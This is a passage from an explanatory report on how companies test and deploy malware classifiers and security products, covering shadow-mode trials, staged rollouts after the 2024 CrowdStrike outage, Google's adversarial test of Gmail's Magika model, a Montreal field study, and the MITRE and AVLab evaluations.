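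It should also state what the testers may not do. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for simulated attacks on large financial firms, has a list that would suit other companies too. It bars testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, changing data or systems in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupting critical functions, testing systems outside the agreed scope, and disclosing results without permission.

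The trial needs a separate privacy review because a trace of what a program did can contain file names, website addresses and document titles. The reviewers decide which of these details the trial needs, how long the company keeps them and whether any go to the vendor.

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in Montreal in which researchers monitored 50 volunteers' laptops for four months. Two university committees examined the plan beforehand, one for computer risks and one for research ethics. The researchers identified each participant by a number, kept the data in a secure area with no internet connection, and destroyed names and contact details three months after the study. When they suspected an infection, they asked for separate consent before collecting the browsing history, network records and suspicious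 files. They also had to report any evidence of a serious crime, but found none.

Employees are in a weaker position than volunteers, because they may fear that refusing will count against them. The company should therefore collect as little as it can, tell employees what it records, and bar managers from using the data to judge anyone's work.

### Shadow mode in practice

Some commercial products already have the settings that shadow mode needs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that each customer's settings determine whether the company's security software observes, detects or prevents malicious activity.

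The old classifier keeps blocking programs during this stage, which cuts short the traces that the new one scores. The software should therefore pass each part of the trace to both classifiers at the same time, and the testers should compare their verdicts up to the moment of the block.

For every run, the software logs the file's digital fingerprint, both scores, and each classifier's running time and version. The Montreal researchers did not record fingerprints of the files their tools flagged. One suspicious program had disappeared by the time the participant brought in the laptop, and a fingerprint might have let the researchers find another copy, according to Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues (2012) in *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies*.

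Recording the version matters because security software changes often. Microsoft may update Defender's detection logic several times a day, according to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, so over 30 days the testers could be measuring dozens of versions. On a live network, it is usually better to let the old product update and record each change, because freezing the updates would leave employees less protected.

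A thirty-day trial covers monthly events such as software updates and the closing of the company's accounts. It also measures the false alarm rate fairly precisely. The company would have to measure a rate of about 0.013% or less to be confident that the true rate is below the pass mark of 0.02%, allowing for the similarity of runs on the same computer.

The testers also need a rule for real malware that only the new classifier flags. Analysts should check these alarms promptly and remove any malware they confirm, because the company cannot leave ransomware running for an experiment. The Montreal researchers similarly gave participants a procedure for removing threats that the antivirus product had missed. Removal does not affect the comparison, because the log already contains both verdicts.

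Even shadow mode should start on a few computers, because software that only records activity can still crash a machine, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed.

### Planting samples safely

The testers begin with harmless stand-ins for malware, such as the EICAR test file, which antivirus products flag by agreement. They send these by every route that malware might take and check that an alarm reaches an analyst each time. Email and web downloads are the obvious routes, but at least 17 of the 95 threats that the antivirus product detected in Montreal had arrived on USB sticks or external drives.

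A harmless stand-in file can test whether alerts reach the analyst, but not whether the classifier recognises malware. A classifier that calls a stand-in benign is correct, so the testers should leave stand-ins out of the detection rate. To test the classifier's judgement on employees' computers, they can give it traces of malware recorded earlier on the test network. The traces are only data and cannot harm the computers, but they do not show how the malware would have behaved there.

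Testers should run working malware, including adversarial samples, only on isolated machines. If they ran it on an employee's computer and the defence failed, they would cause a real infection. The company can instead take a random selection of laptops out of use, remove personal files but keep the installed programs and settings, and connect them only to the contained test network. Unlike virtual copies, these laptops have the hardware and accumulated software of computers in daily use.

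The analysts on duty should not know when a planted sample is due, because they would then watch more closely than usual. But someone senior must have the list of samples, so they can stop an analyst who finds one from disconnecting a whole office. When the stage ends, the testers search the network for the fingerprint of every sample they used.

### Blocking on a few computers

Fifty computers produce about 1,000 undecided program runs a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.02%, the classifier would wrongly block one run every five days. It would encounter a malicious run only about every ten days, so a two-week trial of this size cannot measure how well it detects malware. The trial can show whether computers crash or slow down, whether employees know whom to call, and how quickly staff can restore a program.

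Microsoft suggests updating less valuable machines first, which limits the damage from a fault. But those machines may not resemble the rest of the network, and volunteers with technical skills may not be typical users. In Montreal, participants who reported high computer expertise had 5.5 times the odds of a malware attack, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 30. The company could use low-risk computers for the first 50, when it is mainly looking for crashes, and assign computers at random in the larger groups, when it wants to measure detection.

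The testers should also rehearse the rollback while the group is small. They switch all 50 computers back to logging only, time how long that takes and check that quarantined files return intact.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the wider release

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its security software a small file of detection rules for gathering data on possible new attack techniques. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many kept restarting and crashing. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million devices had already failed, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals and airlines were among the organisations that lost services.

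CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing had not caught the fault. The rules were written for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. In every earlier test and release, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first that required it to, and the software read memory beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows. An automated checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

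This type of rule had passed a stress test in March, and four earlier sets of rules had worked on customers' computers. The stress test and the earlier releases all had the same gap, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. A release to a few hundred machines would have revealed the fault at once.

CrowdStrike released its main software, including the machine-learning models, in stages. New versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the rule files reached everyone faster. A company that tests a classifier should ask how every part of the product reaches its computers, because the model may arrive gradually while a new threshold or blocklist arrives everywhere within minutes.

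CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the rules in stages. Each update goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step, the company waits and collects data, and it withdraws the update if it finds crashes, slow machines or a jump in false alarms. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates in rings and monitor them.

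Larger rollout groups, or rings, are more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault crashes one computer in 100, a ring of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one crash, and a ring of 500 has a chance of more than 99%. This is a reason to pause the rollout at 500 computers even if the first 50 had no trouble.

The outage also shows that withdrawing an update is only part of a rollback plan. Doing so protected computers that had not yet received the faulty file, but did not repair those that could not start. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 1% below its previous level, within the normal weekly variation. The example company needs a way to repair computers that will not start, and enough staff to repair the largest group it updates at once.

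Staging delays protection, however. In the earlier example, the new classifier caught one more adversarial run every two days than the old one, so keeping it off the whole network for four weeks would leave about 14 more runs undetected. Delay may also be getting riskier. Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks* reports that Microsoft wants companies to install Windows updates faster because AI helps criminals exploit flaws sooner. Microsoft still recommends phased rollouts. For the example company, shortening the wait between groups is a better response than skipping a group, since a fault like CrowdStrike's appears within minutes.

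### The Gmail study

A company can run the stages above on its own network, but an attack on a service with outside users needs more restraint. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on Gmail, by a team mostly from Google and Google DeepMind.

Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. Software then identifies the file's type and routes the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. A neural network called Magika helps choose the route. Google had reported that Magika let it send 11% more files to its specialised scanners. Magika does not judge whether a file is malicious, but if it mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine the file.

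Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers had complete knowledge of the model. They did most of the work offline, on 1,130 files of 113 types. For seven common formats, they required the altered files to keep their format and function. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes is almost 1% of its input.

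The researchers got permission from the Gmail team before trying the attack on the live service. They sent one malicious PDF between two of their own accounts so that no other user would receive it, and Gmail delivered it.

The test worked only for a file that Gmail's other rules did not cover. Gmail blocks some attachments, such as Windows programs, based on their file extension, and appears to send files with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies them. A file outside these rules may be harder for the recipient to open, so a real attacker might have had to persuade the victim to help.

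The researchers then tested adversarial training as a defence. It made Magika harder to fool with small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than those used in training still succeeded almost every time. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training allowed 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed 15. The researchers rejected it, partly because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users.

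Keeping a retrained model secret did not work well either. The defence they chose uses one step of a standard encryption method to scramble the bytes with a secret key before the model receives them. An attacker can know the method and train similar models, but without the key those models don't predict the real one's behaviour well. The table gives the offline results.

| Model under attack | What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Share of files misidentified |
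|---|---|---|---|
| Original Magika | The model itself | 13 | 90% |
| Secret retrained version | One similar model | 10 | 35% |
| Version with a secret key | 512 similar models | 50 | 20% |

The first row covers only the seven common formats, so the rows are not exactly comparable. The drop from 90% to 20% also combines two changes, because the attacker lost access to the model when the defence was added. Secrecy alone accounts for some of the improvement, but only against a weak attacker. When the researchers trained many similar models, their success rate against the secret retrained version rose close to their rate against the original. The low rate against 512 models is therefore good evidence that the key itself helped.

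Google put the defence into Gmail. It adds less than a microsecond per file, so it would easily meet a limit on delay. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the key and the model, or could try very many files, might still succeed. Even random changes fool the defended model if there are enough.

The delivered PDF shows that at least one malicious file could pass all of Gmail's checks at that time, and that Magika's weakness was not confined to the offline test. One attempt is too few to estimate a success rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. The result also doesn't represent malware in general, because the researchers had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect.

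That choice also makes the cause less certain. If Gmail's PDF scanner would have missed the file too, misrouting it made no difference. The test therefore needs a control, in which the testers send the same file under the same conditions but without the change aimed at the model. They would learn more from 50 such pairs than from a single delivery, although each extra malicious file adds risk and needs the owner's permission.

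The demonstration also does not measure the defence in use, since the 20% comes from offline tests of the file-type model. It ends at the inbox, and the security software on the recipient's computer might still have stopped the file.

### The Montreal field study

The Gmail researchers chose their own attack, but in the Montreal study, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues waited for whatever malware their participants encountered. They modelled the study on clinical trials, in which researchers follow patients living their normal lives. Trend Micro, which made the antivirus product they tested, helped fund the study.

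The researchers recruited 50 people on and around a university campus, choosing them to vary in age, sex, occupation and field. The participants bought identical Windows 7 laptops at a reduced price, so that they would treat the machines as their own, and used them from November 2011 to February 2012. The researchers paid them up to $400 for attending sessions. The antivirus product sent its detections to a central server, and scripts on each laptop recorded the programs installed, the websites visited and the files downloaded.

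Participants brought in their laptops each month. The researchers ran diagnostic tools to look for malware that the product had missed, and investigated any file they could not confirm was safe. The visits were essential because participants often failed to notice a problem. In the reports linked to missed threats, eight users had noticed something strange and seven had not.

The product detected 95 separate threats on 19 laptops. It missed another 20, which the researchers found on 10 laptops. Twelve of these were unwanted software, seven were adware, which displays advertisements, and one was a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. The table adds approximate 95% ranges from the usual formula for a proportion.

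| Measure | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with a threat that the product detected | 19 of 50 (38%) | 25% to 51% |
| Participants with a threat that the product missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 9% to 31% |
| Threats detected, counting unwanted software as missed | 95 of 115 (83%) | 76% to 90% |
| Threats detected, leaving out missed unwanted software | 95 of 103 (92%) | 87% to 97% |

Two commercial laboratories had measured 98% and 99% for the same product and period. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues conclude that antivirus software protects less well in real life than in the laboratory. The 83% figure supports them, but much of the gap depends on whether a browser toolbar that the user installed unknowingly counts as a threat. If it does not, the top of the range is within a point or two of the laboratory results.

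The ranges for detection are also too narrow, because threats on the same laptop are related. One participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. Without those 28, the product would have detected 67 of 87 threats, or 77%. The count of missed threats is a minimum, since the diagnostic tools may have overlooked some. A few of the 95 detections may also have been false alarms.

The labels changed between publications. In 2012, Lalonde-Lévesque and colleagues classified two of the 20 missed files as clean and nine as adware, and reported finding the 20 on 12 participants' laptops. In 2018, the researchers classified none as clean and seven as adware, and reported 10 affected laptops. Anyone who repeats such a study should settle the definitions before collecting the files.

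The study's estimates of who is at risk are similarly uncertain. Participants who used peer-to-peer file sharing had 13.6 times the odds of a malware attack, but the 95% range ran from 2.6 to 71.5. Taking part may also have changed people's behaviour. Seven of the 50 said it had, and two of them had avoided activities they found embarrassing.

The study demonstrated the method for $23,250, not counting the researchers' own time. To compare four products, Lalonde-Lévesque and colleagues proposed a trial with at least 200 users over four months, costing about $46,000 to $53,000. Two hundred users would still be too few to distinguish products with similar detection rates. At the Montreal rate of about 2.3 threats per person, telling a detection rate of 83% from one of 92% would take more than 90 users per product, even if all threats were independent.

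The researchers studied mass-market attacks and did not set out to cover targeted ones. A similar trial of a defence against adversarial malware might therefore run for months without encountering a relevant sample, which is a bigger limitation than the trial's size.

### Threat-led penetration testing

In threat-led penetration testing, skilled testers try to break into an organisation's live systems by imitating the attackers it is likely to face. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some financial firms to undergo this testing at least once every three years, according to Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*. These firms include the most important banks, large payment companies, major stock exchanges and the biggest insurers, unless the authorities decide that a test is not justified. A European Commission regulation sets out how the tests work.

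A specialist provider spends about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags, in systems that support the firm's critical functions. If they get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the firm can give them help, called a leg-up, such as access to an internal network.

Only a small control team inside the firm, the firm's management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the supervising authority know that a test is under way, and where possible they refer to it by a code name. The firm's defenders, known as the blue team, are not told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual and the result less realistic. The control team has to consult the authority's test managers before it involves any defender.

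A live test can crash systems or expose data, so the control team lead, an employee of the firm who manages the test day to day, has first responsibility for deciding whether to stop it. The control team learns of any detection by staff and contains the response if it escalates too far. The testers must also have kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. After the test, they remove any malware and hidden access they installed and report the accounts they compromised.

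An unannounced test is useful because it evaluates a classifier together with everything around it. A classifier may correctly flag the testers' program and still fail to protect the firm if the alarm waits in a queue for two days. The defenders' response time is also more realistic than in an announced exercise.

The test gives much weaker evidence about the classifier's detection rate. The testers only need to reach the flags, and if they do so with a stolen password and the firm's own administrative tools, the classifier never receives a malicious file. If they do use malware and the defenders catch them, another layer may have raised the alarm. A leg-up may also let the testers bypass the computer where the classifier could have detected their malware.

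The number of attempts is also small. If the testers ran ten different malicious programs and the classifier flagged six, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The testers choose programs that suit their plan, and three years may pass before the next test.

The firm can learn more from the exercise if the testers log every program they run, with its fingerprint, the computer and the time. The firm can then check whether the classifier received each program, what score the program got and what the analysts did next. After the attack, the regulation requires the testers and defenders to review it together, and they may try alternative scenarios on the live systems. Secrecy no longer matters at that point, so the firm could also run the same programs against the old and new classifiers on isolated machines and count how often only one raises an alarm.

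## What independent product tests show

A company choosing a security product can use tests published by other organisations as part of its evidence. These tests cover whole products with several layers of defence, so they give little information about any one classifier. They also use someone else's network and choice of attacks, and sometimes settings that the vendor picked. None of the tests below compares a product with and without a defence against adversarial malware.

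### How MITRE emulates an intrusion

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims, such as stealing passwords, and the techniques they use to achieve them. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate a real group of attackers on a network they have built, and record how each vendor's product responds. Most of the products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which record what happens on computers and raise alarms.

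According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, work on an evaluation starts with threat reports and malware samples. Analysts choose an attack group and break its methods down into steps. Developers then write their own tools to reproduce those steps as a complete break-in, from first access to the theft of data. Other engineers study the traces this leaves to establish what a product should be able to detect.

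MITRE measures detection and protection separately. In the 2024 round, as CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* explains, it first ran attacks to measure detection. The 19 vendors then had a day to change settings or add detection rules before MITRE ran a different set of attacks to measure protection. MITRE scores protection as blocked or not blocked and also records how far the attack got, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*.

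Detection scores are easier to misread. MITRE grades what the product reported at each step, and only the top two grades mean that an administrator got an alarm explaining what the attacker was trying to do. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an article in a German trade magazine, warns that counting every grade above zero produces impressive totals. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so a vendor could have calculated a detection rate above 100%. MITRE publishes no scores or rankings, so any percentage in an advertisement was calculated by someone else, usually the vendor.

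Until 2023, MITRE measured only detection, so a product that raised an alarm at every step would have looked perfect. In 2024 it added harmless activity to the tests and began to count false alarms. Many techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue are also part of ordinary work. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the example of opening a Unix command shell, which an administrator or an attacker might do. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some products detected 100% of the attacks but had a false alarm rate of 90%.

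That 90% does not apply to ordinary program runs, so using it to calculate precision would give a meaningless result. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender called the harmless actions "booby traps", because MITRE plants them on purpose, and said they represent only some of the possible false alarms. The comparison between products is still useful, because a product that raises alarms at most of the planted actions will probably raise many false alarms on a live network too.

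### The December 2025 round

In the round it published in December 2025, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access and then exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that uses custom malware. Eleven vendors took part, and MITRE included attacks on cloud services for the first time.

According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the network was larger and more complex than before and included computers without the vendor's software, which were a blind spot for many products. There were two detection tests, one for each group, and seven protection tests. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, in which the attacker tampered with login services, because it was hard to distinguish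 the attack from legitimate administration, even though the testers had planned every action.

IT-Administrator recalculated the detection results from MITRE's data. It counted only the top two grades and left out detections that appeared after a change of settings.

| | Mustang Panda | Scattered Spider | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 28 | 62 | 90 |
| Steps detected by the median product | 19 | 21 | 33 |

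Three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps without a false alarm. The other eight raised 40 false alarms in total, including 12 from one of the better detectors. The weakest product detected 10 steps. One product detected 23 of the 28 steps in the Mustang Panda attack and none in the Scattered Spider attack. The results for each attack are therefore more useful than the total to a buyer who mainly wants protection from malware.

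The 90 steps come from only two intrusions, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests. A product also does not need to detect every step, since one early alert may be enough to stop an intruder. Alert counts need careful interpretation too. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of alerts per attack because their products combine related events into one case, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds.

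The three products without false alarms did well, but a few planted actions are too few to establish a false alarm rate. By the rule of three, a product would have to raise no alarms on about 15,000 independent harmless events to support a claim that its rate is at most 0.02%. MITRE's network also lacks the old systems and lists of exceptions that companies accumulate over the years. IT-Administrator considers these the main source of trouble in daily operation.

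### The vendors that withdrew and the 2026 round

Thirty vendors took part in the MITRE Evaluations test in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Microsoft had used the test to promote its product as recently as December 2024. Palo Alto Networks said it still took part in other independent tests.

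Others suggested further reasons. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity. Vishal Santharam of the software company ManageEngine said MITRE had begun counting alerts in 2024, and that the cloud attacks were new territory for vendors.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted part of the criticism. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the test takes a lot of vendors' time, and that his team tries to make it harder every year but does not always get the balance right. He also said that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed.

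Outsiders cannot verify the three companies' motives, but the effect on the results matters more to buyers. Vendors choose whether to take part, and those that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away, so the published results may be better than the market average. But a product's absence is not evidence that it is weak. IT-Administrator suggests that buyers accept any independent test from the past three years, because requiring a MITRE result would exclude much of the market.

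MITRE set up an advisory council for the ATT&CK programme in February (MITRE, 2026), and Clancy planned to revive the vendor forum. According to a notice in *RSAC Conference 2026* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026), the 2026 round will have a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results". If this means vendors can no longer change settings during the test, the results will be closer to what a customer gets. The 2026 results do not appear to be out as of 5 December 2026. MITRE released the results of the previous two rounds in December.

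According to Poireault, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have also joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British testing company SE Labs. Testing was due to run from July to October 2026, with results expected in January 2027. SE Labs follows each attack to its end, which shows whether a product stopped the intruder or only raised an alarm. It does not tell vendors when attacks will come, and it encourages them to submit the settings that typical customers use.

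### AMTSO's standard and sandbox framework

Most commercial laboratories design their own tests. The standards organisation AMTSO, whose members include both testers and vendors, sets rules for running them. Its *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), an early draft, specifies what testers and vendors must tell each other, and how. The current version is 1.3.

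Under this standard, a laboratory publishes a test plan before it starts. The plan covers the products, method, schedule, scoring, funding and handling of disputes. The laboratory also promises to treat all products fairly and equally and to disclose any known imbalance in the design. Vendors can become participants, which gives them certain rights in return for certain promises. A laboratory can also test products from vendors that are not participants. AMTSO publishes notices of tests and reports on whether they complied with the standard.

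Compliance is good evidence that vendors knew the rules and could object, but it doesn't show that the attacks were realistic or the sample large enough, as AVLab's test below illustrates.

AMTSO also has guidance for companies comparing sandboxes, which they might use to examine files that their classifier cannot label with confidence. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026) has seven indicators for rating a sandbox, including analysis, resistance to evasion, speed and reporting. The evaluator scores each indicator's listed features as 0 (not available), 3 (limited), 5 (comprehensive) or 10 (exceptional). Buyers can weight the indicators to suit their purpose. The seventh indicator, added in September 2026, covers whether a sandbox can examine a language model by sending it prompts and reporting its behaviour. This indicator has no default weight yet.

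The list for resistance to evasion is useful even without the scores, because it addresses the reasons malware stays idle or produces misleading traces. It includes shortening long waits, hiding signs of a virtual machine, simulating mouse movements, and making the machine look used. But test samples are optional, so a sandbox could earn a high score for having a feature without anyone checking that malware runs in it. Miller works for OPSWAT and Hund for VMRay, both of which sell sandboxes.

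The final score also needs care. If S is a product's weighted sum, and S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest sums among the products compared, then

score = 100 × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

Three sandboxes with sums of 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0 would score 0, 50 and 100. If the evaluator added a fourth with a sum of 2.0, the first three would score 80, 90 and 100, although nothing about them had changed. Buyers should therefore ask for the sums.

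### AVLab's 2026 test

AVLab, a Polish foundation, tests security products for Windows every other month and describes its process in *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026). Its system collects web addresses of malware several times a day from public feeds and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers). It discards exact duplicates and runs each remaining file for nine minutes on an unprotected machine. Software with more than 100 rules then checks the logs for signs of harm, such as encrypted files, and AVLab keeps only the files whose logs contain such signs.

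This procedure removes idle malware, but it also removes malware that recognises a virtual machine and does nothing. Public feeds contain mostly files that someone has already identified, so they are unlikely to include adversarial samples made for a single target. Nobody alters the files to beat the product under test. The duplicate check compares digital fingerprints, so two versions of one file that differ by a single byte count as two samples.

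Each product runs on its own virtual Windows 11 machine with internet access, so it can use its vendor's cloud service. It has default settings or stricter ones that the vendor requested, and AVLab discloses any change. All the machines download the same file at the same time, through a browser and from the original address. The plan names Firefox in the procedure and Opera elsewhere, which anyone repeating the test would have to clear up. AVLab then records one of three outcomes:

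- pre-launch, if the product stops the file in the browser, on the disk or while the test system moves it between folders;
- post-launch, if the file runs and the product then blocks it;
- fail, if the malware infects the machine.

AVLab counts a product as protecting the user whether it blocks malware before or after launch. A post-launch block could come minutes after the malware started, since AVLab collects its logs after nine minutes. AVLab also measures the time from download until the product deals with the threat, and publishes the average, shortest and longest times. A buyer should look at the longest time and the share of pre-launch blocks as well as the headline rate.

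From 2026, a product must score at least 99.6% to earn AVLab's top certificate, up from 99%. If a round had 500 samples, that would allow two misses. A product with a true rate of 99% would still pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99.6% would fail about one time in three. Results from several rounds in a row are therefore better evidence than one certificate.

The plan does not mention counting false alarms, so under its rules a program that blocked every download would score 100%. AMTSO's *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026) nevertheless confirms that the first two rounds of 2026 complied with AMTSO's standard. Of the 15 products it lists, only Avast's had a vendor with participant status.

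Vendors can also affect which results appear. A vendor whose product AVLab has included can ask to opt out after receiving the first data. If the two agree, AVLab can drop disputed samples, withhold the vendor's results or publish them without the product's name. Inclusion in a single test is free, but vendors pay for detailed data and the right to use the certificate in marketing. Other laboratories also publish incomplete results. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) names the 11 products that passed its test of 50 multi-stage attacks but not the three that failed, so a buyer cannot tell whether an unlisted product failed or never took part.

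### Tuning and adaptive attackers

MITRE names the group it will imitate months in advance, so vendors can adjust their products to that group. Lex Crumpton of MITRE points out in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors do not know which of the group's techniques MITRE will choose. Brook Chelmo of the security company Exabeam uses the term "MITRE mode" for the resulting settings, which nobody would use in daily operation. Buyers should ask for the exact settings and run their own trial with them. If those settings raise too many false alarms for a buyer, the published detection rate does not apply to that buyer.

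AVLab suggests that vendors who publish threat statistics use its test server's address to exclude the server's data. This creates a different weakness, because a vendor's cloud service could in principle use the same address to flag test files more readily. There is no sign that any vendor has done so, but a laboratory can prevent it by changing addresses without notice.

MITRE's attackers follow a plan based on past intrusions, and AVLab uses whatever samples are circulating that month, so neither test adapts to the product. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports figures from Picus, a company that sells attack simulations. Defences on live networks blocked 94% of attempts to steal passwords with one well-known tool when it used its most familiar method, and 3% when it used a quieter one. An attacker who failed with the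 first method could switch to the second. Picus has a commercial interest in such findings, and its figures count single actions, not whole attacks.

### What a buyer still has to measure

The table lists what a buyer can take from published tests and what is left for its own trial.

| Question | Published evidence | Left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product stop common malware? | Several rounds of a test such as AVLab's | Check that its own version and settings match |
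| How far does an intruder get? | MITRE's protection results, and PIVOT's once they are out | Repeat the most relevant attack on a test network |
| How many false alarms will analysts get? | MITRE's counts, which can identify a noisy product | Run the product in shadow mode on its own computers |
| How much does the product slow computers down? | Nothing in MITRE's or AVLab's results | Measure delay and load on employees' laptops |
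| Does a defence stop adversarial malware? | Nothing | Attack the product with and without the defence, on a fixed budget |

Published results are most useful for making a shortlist. The example company could drop products that repeatedly miss common malware or block harmless activity in MITRE's test. It could then run two or three of the rest in shadow mode, because Bridges and colleagues found that false alarms can cost more than a product saves.

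## Deciding on deployment and testing again afterwards

By the end of its trials, the example company has tested the adversarially trained classifier offline, on a test network and in 30 days of shadow mode. The results in the table below conflict. They are invented, and the pass marks come from the sample sheet.

| Test | New classifier | Old classifier | Pass mark for the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
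| Offline: altered files detected | 88% | 35% | None |
| Test network: altered files stopped after 200 tries each | 66% | 41% | At least 70%, and 30 points above the old one |
| Shadow mode: ordinary malware detected | 49% | 50% | At least 45%, and at most two points below the old one |
| Shadow mode: false alarms a day | 35 | 18 | At most 20 |

### Weighing the results

The offline result should get the least weight, because the other tests are closer to the company's own network. A good offline result can't make up for missing a minimum in another test, because the defence has to meet each minimum separately.

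The next step is to check whether chance could explain the missed targets. With 400 files in the test network, the margin of error for 66% is about five points, so the true figure could be above 70%. The false alarm result is clearer. The three million runs in shadow mode count as about 97,000 independent ones, which puts the true rate between 0.023% and 0.047%, entirely above the 0.02% target.

If one malicious run a day is adversarial, a gain of 25 points means one more detection every four days. Over those four days, the new classifier also raises 68 more false alarms than the old one, which take about 11 hours to check and cost roughly $700. Stopping ransomware could be worth $700, but the two analysts have only five hours a day between them, and checking 35 false alarms and five correct ones takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the queue would grow every day. The gain is probably overstated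 too, because the old classifier would also catch more if the company let it raise 35 false alarms a day.

The shadow-mode log can show where the false alarms come from. Suppose 24 of the 35 daily false alarms come from the computers of 400 software engineers, who build and run new programs all day. The other 4,600 computers produce 11 a day, a rate of 0.012%.

### Four options

| Option | For | Against |
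|---|---|---|
| Reject the new classifier | No extra alarms, and the old classifier still protects the network | Gives up the gain on adversarial malware |
| Use it as advice to analysts | A wrong verdict does not stop anyone's work | The malware may have done its damage before an analyst reads the advice |
| Let it block programs on some computers | Protects most of the network at an acceptable false alarm rate | The company picked those computers after seeing their results |
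| Retrain it | Deals with the cause of the false alarms | The retrained classifier has not passed any test |

Rejection would be right if the gain disappeared when the testers compared both classifiers at the same false alarm rate. Here the gain is probably real, though smaller than the company wanted.

Analysts have limited time each day to check the new classifier's advice. The old classifier's 23 alarms take them 3 hours and 50 minutes, which leaves 70 minutes, enough for seven more alarms. The software could therefore show them the seven highest-scoring files that only the new classifier flags. It could also add the new classifier's verdict to alarms the old one has already raised, which takes no extra time.

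The new classifier needs another month in shadow mode before it starts blocking files on the 4,600 computers, because a group chosen for its good results tends to do worse on new data. If the rate stayed at 0.012% for 30 days, the upper end of its range would be about 0.019%, just within the limit. The company could then begin a staged release to those computers and keep the old classifier on the engineers' machines.

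To retrain, the company would add the engineers' programs to the benign training data, then repeat the test-network attack and the month in shadow mode. The sensible plan is to treat the current version's output as advice in the meantime, and not let any version block programs until it has met every target.

The company should not raise the limit to 35 false alarms to fit the result. Hiring a third analyst would justify a new limit, but only for a test on new data.

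### Why a pass expires

Passing a test shows only how one version of a classifier handled the software and attacks of that period. *Trident* (2026) cites research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and modify them until no product detects them. Benign software changes too, and in Luo's *Whetstones* experiment false alarms rose within about a week.

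Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, turned the measurement of this ageing into a standard method. They kept the existing rule that training data must be older than test data and added two:

- within each test period, the malicious and benign apps come from the same dates;
- the share of malware in the test data matches the share in real use, which they estimated at 10% for Android apps.

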